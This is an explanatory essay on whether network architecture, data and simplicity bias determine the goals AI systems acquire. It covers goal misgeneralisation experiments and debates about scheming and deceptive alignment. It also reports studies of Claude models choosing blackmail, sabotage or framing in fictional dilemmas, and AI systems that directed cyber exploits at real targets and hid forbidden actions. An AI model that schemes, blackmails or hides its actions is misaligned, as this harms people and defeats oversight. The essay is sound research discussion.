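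Outside estimates also attribute more of the progress to algorithms than to compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. These rates equal about 2.6 doublings a year from algorithms and 1.6 to 2 from compute, so algorithms account for roughly 56 to 62 per cent of the total. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of overall progress at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent.

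This would refute the view that only the quantity of computation matters, but not Sutton's view, which calls for better algorithms that scale. Whether it supports building in human-like priors depends on what the improvements are. The leading labs keep many of these improvements secret, but the best-known improvements contain no mechanisms specific to objects, agents or number.

One is the reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined benchmark index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time these models appeared. It also reports that the top score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning model came out, compared with 6 for models without such training. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning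 was an important cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effects of other changes.

Another is the mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses it to illustrate improvements whose benefits grow with computation. In an invented example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Sutton recommends this kind of algorithm, but a researcher who tested it only on small models might have discarded it.

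Human knowledge still enters in other ways. Karpathy points out that engineers choose the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that people write or select the examples for earlier stages. Rogers cites an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that this reinforcement learning currently takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining does. Writing out a solution step by step resembles how people work, but the model learned to do it from human text and from rewards, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone built a theory of human thought into the architecture.

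### The research bets of 2026

General models have kept improving with scale. As of late 2026, they carry out many long, complicated tasks without supervision and write working software. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The news site Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working. Sutton regards mathematics as a special case because, as in Go, the rules for each step are known in advance.

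People still need far less experience than machines do to learn some skills. Transformer's reporter learned to drive with 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison overstates the gap, because the reporter had already spent years learning to see, move and understand other people. But investors have put billions of dollars into companies that hope to close this gap or overcome other limits of language models. Several are working on world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change and what an action will do.

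| Company | Approach | What it assumes a system needs | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World model with planning | Prediction of abstract features instead of pixels or words, and a way to learn from its own actions | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World model | A representation of what exists, beyond what a viewer would see | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World model | Prediction learned from much more video | $310 million |
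| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | A general method of learning from trial and error | Over $1 billion |
| Oak Lab (Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed) | Learning that never stops | A separate learning speed for every weight, and a steady supply of new random units | – |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | Neurosymbolic: a language model joined to explicit symbolic reasoning | A graph of concepts that the system can revise | $13.5 million |

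These companies mostly build in ways of learning and let their systems learn the content. None of the approaches in the table starts from Spelke's core systems or Marcus's list, although LeCun has separately proposed hard-wired cost functions that would act as drives. Unreasonable Labs, which relies most on explicit structure, has raised by far the least money of the companies with known funding.

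The world-model companies assume that predicting text is a poor way to learn how the world works. The evidence is mixed. Transformer describes a small language model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello and came to represent the board internally. Another network learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible streets. World models also have problems. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, compares the current ones to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. First-person video of everyday tasks is also much harder to collect than text.

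Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab both aim to learn from experience instead of human data. Silver's main precedent is AlphaZero, but Karpathy doubts that it carries over, because Go is a simple, closed environment. Sutton and Javed also object to relying on simulations that people write. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep learning after its designers have finished. When their interviewer at Sequoia Capital pointed out that some self-driving cars train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differed from the road.

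In a demonstration by Unreasonable Labs, an engineer asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar, though neither of them is an expert. Scientists had also been publishing such designs for decades, so the demonstration doesn't show that the system's symbolic part helped.

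The next architecture might also come from language models. Marblestone thinks they could invent a way for machines to keep learning, but not soon, while others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. An architecture designed this way could have as much built-in structure as Marcus wants and still follow Sutton's advice, since Sutton asks that the search for good approximations "be by our methods, not by us".

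## Experiments on whether architecture changes behaviour and goals

The bitter lesson is about how capable a system can become, not what it will use its capabilities for. Architecture sometimes affects how a network generalises from ambiguous data, so it might also affect which goals the network acquires. If so, a more human-like architecture might lead to more human-like goals. Several experiments are relevant to this idea, though most vary something other than the architecture.

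### Behaviour, goals and values

Suppose a program books journeys. Its behaviour is what it does in a particular situation, such as choosing the 9.15 train to Leeds. A goal is an outcome it brings about in varied situations. If the program books a coach when the 9.15 isn't running, its goal is probably to get the user to Leeds, not to book that train. A value is a lasting preference that applies across many goals and limits how the program pursues them. If the program never falsely claims a discount, and is just as truthful when it writes reports or negotiates prices, honesty may be one of its values.

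A single action fits many goals, just as the five labelled rows in the three-input example fit eight functions. A test of goals therefore needs situations in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. To isolate the effect of architecture, experimenters would also have to train networks with different architectures on the same data, with the same objective and the same order of examples. They would need to train several copies of each network from different random seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the initial weights. Architecture matters if networks with different architectures differ more from each other than copies of the same network do.

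Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a system's actions determine what it encounters next. Two networks that start in the same maze soon receive different images. Language models trained on a fixed text don't have this problem.

### Coins, mazes and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents (systems that act and receive rewards) to play simple video games. In one, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

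This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that fitted the training data but was not the one the designers intended. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. To make the difference precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

- goal-seeking: p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R
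- fixed responses: p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules d that link each observation to an action

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second. The researchers checked the definition on program-generated paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for a path that led to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation is impractical for most real tasks, so in the video games the researchers inferred the goals from behaviour.

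| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Usually went to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line anywhere | Red line and yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected every key before opening the last chests |

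Even in CoinRun, it is not obvious which goal the agent learned, because each level also ends at a wall. The agent's network has shared layers that feed two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although both were trained on the same games.

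Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm, because the training data are consistent with more than one goal. They expect an agent to learn a substitute goal if that goal uses simpler features or brings more frequent feedback than the intended one. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test the effect of architecture, because all the game-playing agents had the same convolutional design. They do show that data matter, since putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

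### One architecture with many preferences

The agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, which suggests that its architecture biases it towards colour over shape, much as ResNet-50 seemed biased towards texture. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents with the same architecture and testing them in over 10 million episodes.

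Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found problems with the original maze. The program shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent received it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows. They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours. They also used mazes of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. These changes cut a training run from about 40 hours of chip time to 40 minutes.

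Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. An agent's preference was the share of mazes in which it reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference. They measured competence by route length, which averaged 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one.

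Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The agents mostly stayed competent with the red and green lines, but some did not with a blue line.

To a person, it looks as if some agents had learned the shape and others the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain most of the pattern by the way computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so on a black background the objects appear in these channels:

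| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

During training, an agent earned the same reward whether it found the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. In the test, an agent that relied on one channel would miss a line of the other colour. For example, an agent that relied on red would miss a green line and go to the yellow gem.

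Further tests support this explanation. The textured backgrounds in the original mazes contained unequal amounts of each colour, which may have favoured one channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the backgrounds black and trained 100 new agents, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, accounting for 56 per cent of the variation between agents.

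The colour channel can't be the whole explanation, because a yellow gem and a green line are both visible in the green channel, and relying on that channel wouldn't make an agent prefer the line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape. Rare seeds also produced unusual preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

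### Why one trained network is not enough

The seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the differences between agents. The architecture can't have caused these differences, because all the agents shared it. Agents with this architecture could learn any of several goals, and which one they learned depended partly on chance.

Experimenters therefore need to train more than one network of each architecture before claiming that architecture fixed a goal. Suppose that architecture has no effect, and that half of all networks prefer the green line and half the red. An experimenter who trains one network of each of two architectures will find different preferences half the time, and might wrongly conclude that architecture was responsible. With ten networks of each, all ten of one architecture would prefer green and all ten of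 the other red by chance only about once in 500,000 experiments.

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that the architecture caused a preference either. Most of the first 100 agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiment preferred the gem to the red line, but the background textures probably contributed to that preference. An architecture could still make some goals more likely than others, but the experiment can't measure this because it tested only one architecture.

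### Three architectures trained on the same text

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, made a much better comparison of architectures, but they measured word predictions rather than goals. They trained three kinds of language model with 130 to 169 million parameters:

- a transformer
- RWKV, a recurrent network whose design allows training to process many tokens in parallel
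- Mamba, a state-space model, which carries information from earlier text forward in a running summary

Michaelov and colleagues trained six copies of each of three architectures from different seeds. For each seed, all three architectures received the same passages at the same training steps. The researchers saved each model at 73 points in training and recorded the probabilities it gave to about 78,000 words in sentences that were not in the training data. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 across both architectures and seeds.

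The models also went through the same phases. Their predictions first reflected how common each word was, then increasingly how often it followed the words before it. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in transformers with up to 12 billion parameters. They suggest that the task of predicting the next word may influence these phases more than anything else, including architecture.

This is strong evidence that the three architectures make similar predictions on ordinary text early in training, but much weaker evidence about their goals. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14 per cent of the variation unshared, and some of the agreement comes from simple facts, such as that "the" is more common than "thesis". Two models could agree on almost every sentence and still act differently in the few situations where their goals conflict. Kharitonov and Chaabouni found differences between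 architectures when they tested networks on strings for which two rules gave different answers.

The models were also small and learned from about 2 billion tokens, far less text than current language models use. Michaelov and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions or carry out tasks, and did not test their values.

### Human-like similarities and human values

Architecture might also affect values indirectly, by changing which things a network treats as similar. Suppose a household robot is penalised for stealing sweets. If it represents stealing money as a similar action, it can avoid stealing money without trying it first. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether representing similarity as humans do makes this kind of learning faster and safer.

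They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a coin from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and difficulty. Other people judged how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs. The researchers obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. They defined a model's representational alignment as the rank correlation between its scores and people's, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. The experiment then had three steps:

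1. A simple learning program receives one model's similarity scores, which stay fixed.
2. The program makes 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with a limited selection available each time. After each choice, it receives a reward close to people's average rating of the action, and uses it to update its estimates for similar actions.
3. The program chooses among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

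Programs with more human-like similarities tended to make better choices. For morality, representational alignment correlated at 0.63 with average reward on new actions and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices (actions rated below 50). During learning, the correlation with reward was 0.36, but programs with higher alignment made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues report that these were mostly borderline cases, and that severely bad choices became rarer. Human-like similarities did not help the program predict how difficult new actions were, perhaps because difficulty varies from person to person.

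As a control, the researchers also used the length of each description as the reward and similarity in length as the program's similarity scores. The table gives the average reward during learning.

| Similarity scores | Reward for morality | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Based on length | 44.1 | 80.4 |

Human similarities helped with moral ratings but were not best for every task. On new actions, however, they did slightly better than length-based scores even when the reward was for length (48.3 versus 44.3). Wynn and colleagues found that the length-based scores were very sensitive to how they divided the actions between the two phases.

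The language models differ in many ways besides their similarity scores, so comparing them doesn't establish causation. Two other experiments changed the scores directly. In a simulation, Wynn and colleagues corrupted the scores by varying amounts, and the program's choices got worse. They also moved each language model's scores gradually towards people's, and the choices improved. These results show that the similarity scores affected learning. The simulation is less informative, because the researchers calculated its correct similarities from the moral scores that the program had to learn.

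Neither experiment shows that architecture affects values, because the program received its similarities ready-made. Human-like similarities also don't give a system human values. In these experiments the values came from the rewards, and the same similarities should help a program just as much if it is rewarded for actions that people condemn.

### Changing the data for one model

Work on Anthropic's Claude models shows how much behaviour can change when the architecture stays the same. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different additional training. They then measured how often each copy acted unethically in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal.

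| Additional training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also tends to discuss its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user facing a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The last two kinds of training had the same effect on this test, but the model trained to give advice did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the tested behaviour without improving the model's values as broadly. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent.

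Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude had been falling back on expectations from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though its architecture and weights were the same.

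These experiments show that data can have a large effect, but they don't compare it with the effect of architecture. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two classes of Claude model and say that they lack systematic evidence about how their methods work at other scales.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have also misbehaved outside fictional dilemmas, directing cyber exploits at real people and systems and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to infer a model's goals from what it writes.

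Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked in longer conversations, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on a benchmark the agents had not used. Training can therefore generalise well, at least for problems that researchers already know how to measure.

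### How to compare architectures directly

None of these experiments trains different architectures on the same data and then tests their goals or values. Such an experiment could start with the simplified maze, which takes little compute. At 40 minutes a run, training 100 agents with each of three architectures would take about 200 hours of chip time, if all three train equally fast. The experimenters could train corresponding agents of each architecture on the same mazes and compare how many of each architecture prefer the green line.

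A test of values would need more capable language models, trained in parallel like those of Michaelov and colleagues. Experimenters could then train them all on the same customer service examples, in which the honest answer is always the one company policy requires, and test them on cases where the policy requires a lie. If most copies of one architecture told the truth and most copies of another followed the policy, that would be evidence that architecture had affected which value they learned.

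## Whether a bias towards simplicity favours unwanted goals

When several goals fit the training data equally well, something else has to determine which one a network acquires. Some AI safety researchers argue that training tends to find the simplest goal, and that for very capable systems this may be a goal nobody intended. There is good evidence that networks favour simple functions, but it is much less clear that they also favour simple goals.

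### Random networks and simple functions

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how unevenly these settings are divided among functions. Their network had seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 units. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can represent almost all of them. They drew random weights up to ten billion times, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared.

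If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. In fact, some simple functions appeared very often. Valle Pérez and colleagues extrapolated from the counts and estimated that the probabilities of the functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. The results fit an upper bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the bound.

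The ideal measure of K would be Kolmogorov complexity, but no program can compute it in general. The researchers instead wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that repeat earlier patterns. For example, 64 copies of "01" score low, while a record of 128 coin flips usually scores high. A function's probability also correlated with other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. These measures sometimes differ on which functions are simple, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which one best captures real-world regularities.

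### How strong the bias has to be

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias explains generalisation by varying its strength. They changed the spread of the random initial weights in a network whose units apply an S-shaped function called tanh. A wider spread weakens such a network's preference for simple functions. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 rows and tested it on the rest.

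A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training rows did no better than chance on the test rows. The network with the strong bias generalised well when the true function was simple. The network with the weak bias did much worse, although it still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Both networks did badly when the true function was complex.

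A factor of 10²⁵ was too small because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With the strong bias, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^−K. This cancels the growth, so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of 40 bits would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

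Mingard and colleagues then combined the probabilities from random weights with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The combination closely predicted the complexity of the functions that networks learned, which means that much of the bias towards simplicity was present before training. Networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects showed a similar pattern. They add that the optimiser may introduce further biases, especially in large language models.

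### The argument about goals

A schemer, as Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the term, is an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that training will produce something similar by default. One version of the argument assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes:

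1. If training is varied and difficult enough, a model can do well only by understanding what its designers want and how training works.
2. Such a model could behave perfectly in training for at least three reasons. It might have the intended goal. It might aim to find out what its designers want and do that. Or it might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well so that training leaves this goal unchanged.
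3. These models behave identically in training, so inductive bias determines which one training produces.
4. All three need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ in complexity only in their goals.
5. Training favours simple algorithms.
6. The first two goals become more complex as the designers' wishes do. The third can be the simplest long-term goal there is, such as collecting gold coins.
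7. If the designers' wishes are complex enough, training therefore favours the third model.

Hubinger compares the three kinds of model to Jesus Christ, who wants what God wants; Martin Luther, who studies the Bible to find out what God wants; and Blaise Pascal, who obeys to avoid punishment. There is only one possible model like Christ but many like Pascal, because a model like Pascal can care about anything.

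The first premise makes this case different from the CoinRun agent's. Putting the coin in random places mostly corrected that agent, but a schemer would fetch the coin wherever it was. Hubinger also gives a version in which the path of training matters, and training turns a rough early goal into a long-term one. This happens because a model with a long-term goal has a reason to use everything it knows about what its designers want.

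### One short goal and many long ones

The argument depends on both the length of each goal and the number of goals. Suppose that training produces a goal of k bits with probability proportional to 2^−k. Suppose also that the intended goal has 13 bits, and that 1,000 unwanted goals that fit the training behaviour equally well have 20 bits each. Each unwanted goal is then 2⁷ = 128 times less likely than the intended one, but together they are about 8 times as likely.

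| Length of each unwanted goal | Likelihood of each, relative to the intended goal | Likelihood of all 1,000, relative to the intended goal | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1/128 | 7.8 | 11% |
| 25 bits | 1/4,096 | 0.24 | 80% |

A thousand unwanted goals of equal length are together about as likely as one goal 10 bits shorter, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each unwanted goal takes 25 bits, 12 more than the intended one, together they are only a quarter as likely as the intended goal. But if there are more goals at greater lengths, as there are more functions, the extra length may not help. With 32,000 unwanted goals of 25 bits, they would together again be 7.8 times as likely as the intended one.

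Hubinger describes the problem in terms of how many bits "underwater" the intended goal is. In the first row it is about 3 bits underwater, so a change to training that made it 8 times as likely, relative to the others, would make the odds about even. Hubinger thinks 10 bits might be manageable and 10,000 might require a completely different way of training, but doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

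### How much simpler a schemer's goal could be

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". It can refer to the length of the model's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language, or to the number of parameters the model needs to encode that algorithm. Some people also call a hypothesis simple because it is probable. Simpler outcomes are then more likely by definition, so simplicity in this sense gives no independent reason to expect schemers.

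Carlsmith thinks that a schemer's goal could be simpler than the intended one, but probably not by much. A schemer needs a concept of honesty to imitate it, so it can't save parameters by leaving the concept out. It could only save them in how it marks a concept as its goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

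Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith's preferred explanation is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work, and freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if each extra bit halves the probability, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, and the experiments on random networks measured functions, not ways of marking concepts as goals.

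The fourth premise is also doubtful, because deciding when to behave well and when to stop may need extra parameters as well as extra time. And if training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, that goal might have nothing to do with the training tasks. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

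Hubinger accepts that schemers need more computation, because they must work out that good behaviour serves their goal. Carlsmith considers this the main argument against expecting schemers based on the properties of the finished model. Hubinger doubts that it offers much protection, citing translation models in which the smallest network that fitted the training data performed worst on test data. He infers that a preference for fast algorithms would make models less useful. But a network's size limits how much it can store as well as how much it can compute, so the translation result is weak evidence about speed.

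### Whether counting proves anything

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two counting arguments. The strict one is that more schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so training will probably select a schemer. The hazy one, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

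Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent. They apply the counting argument to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost all the functions that fit the 992 examples get most of the others wrong. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network would fail on new problems, but it succeeded. In another experiment, researchers showed that networks can represent bad solutions by deliberately training them to be almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data.

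Belrose and Pope attribute the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. Applied to the orientations of a die, the principle gives the wrong answer, because a die almost never comes to rest on a corner. It lands on each face equally often because people designed it to. They also argue that a goal is a way of describing a network's behaviour, not a separate part of the network that training fills in, so there is nothing more basic than behaviour to count.

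In the discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes replies that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent, provided one counts specifications rather than functions. Suppose a model's memory holds 30 bits. A goal that takes 13 bits leaves 17 free, so 2¹⁷ settings of the memory produce it. A goal that takes 20 bits leaves 10 free, so only 2¹⁰ settings produce it. The first goal is 128 times as common, which is also the ratio of the weights 2^−13 and 2^−20. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise, because simple functions have far more specifications than complicated ones.

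This answers the comparison with addition, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely, which still depends on how many unwanted goals there are and how long their specifications are. Byrnes also assumes that the system can already plan long-term and deceive, and accepts that we can infer very little about other systems from counting.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* continued the dispute in 2026 with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint in the disc. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen.

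One reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny part of almost any reasonable space. The author replied that very few possible DNA sequences produce an animal with legs, but evolution produces legs readily. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the less the space reflects how AI systems are trained.

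### Where architecture enters

Architecture affects which computations are short and which are fast. Suppose a planning step takes 1,000 weights and a model has to perform it ten times in a row. A network with separate weights in each layer needs 10,000 weights, while a recurrent network that reuses them needs 1,000. Recurrence makes the algorithm ten times shorter but no faster. Depth also limits computation, because a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it produces an output.

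It is unclear whether any of this favours schemers. Easier planning would also help a model with the intended goal, so only the difficulty of the schemer's additional reasoning matters. Belrose and Pope argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape. But language models already respond to small cues, such as a single "not" that reverses the right answer, and they can extend their reasoning by writing out intermediate steps.

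Mingard and colleagues provide some evidence that architecture affects the general preference for simplicity, though their experiments didn't measure goals. The spread of initial weights mattered a lot in their tanh networks but made almost no difference in networks with a more common type of unit. Adding layers also made the tanh networks generalise less well on images.

### From simple functions to goals

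A more basic objection is that inductive bias and scheming describe a system at different levels. Inductive bias usually refers to something like a preference for repeated patterns or smooth curves, whereas scheming concerns why a system behaves as it does across many situations. A theory of how models acquire goals must be consistent with what researchers know about simpler biases, but knowing those biases may not be enough to predict which goals a model acquires.

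The two kinds of simplicity can also differ. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the complexity of a list of outputs, while Hubinger is concerned with the length of the algorithm that produces them. In training, a schemer and a model with the intended goal produce the same outputs, so a measure of those outputs can't distinguish them. Researchers have measured the preference for simple functions in small networks and image classifiers, but the lengths of goals, how many goals fit a given training process, and the rule that relates length to probability are all assumptions.

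Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that the missing link is how training data shape a model's internal structure. They use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. It measures a solution's complexity by a number λ, which is lower when the error stays low over a wider region of weights around the solution. After n examples, the odds of a simple solution against a more complex one are approximately:

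log odds = Δλ × log n − ΔL × n

Here Δλ is how much lower the simple solution's λ is, and ΔL is how much higher its average error is. If Δλ is 5 and ΔL is 0.01, the simple solution is favoured up to about 4,200 examples. A simplified version of what the designers wanted could therefore be favoured at first, even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

If a schemer behaves perfectly in training, ΔL is zero. If it is also the simpler solution, more data of the same kind only increase its advantage. Different data might still reduce this advantage, because λ depends on the data as well as the network.

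Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, because ordinary training is not Bayesian learning. They cite one experiment in which small transformers followed the predicted order, first approaching a simpler solution that generalised and later settling on a more complex one that memorised the training tasks.

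## Proposals to build in drives and values

If training can produce a goal that nobody intended, engineers might try to build in part of the goal themselves. People are a partial precedent because they seem to be born with drives, which are fixed, unlearned sources of reward or penalty, such as hunger and pain. Several researchers have proposed giving AI systems such drives, including social ones such as sympathy. The difficulty is explaining how a fixed mechanism could recognise the situations that should trigger them.

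### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem in *Two subsystems* (2026), a chapter of an online series on brain-like AI. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain and includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning algorithms and general wiring are innate, but its connection strengths start out random, so its early outputs are useless.

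The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific rules shaped by evolution. Some rules produce reflexes, such as goosebumps in the cold. Others send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified illustration, a human and a squirrel learn different things because the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

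Each subsystem does its own sensory processing. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often an attacking bird, and a brainstem circuit makes the mouse run when it sees one. The visual cortex may also learn to represent such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. The reflex therefore needs its own detector, which is in the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem.

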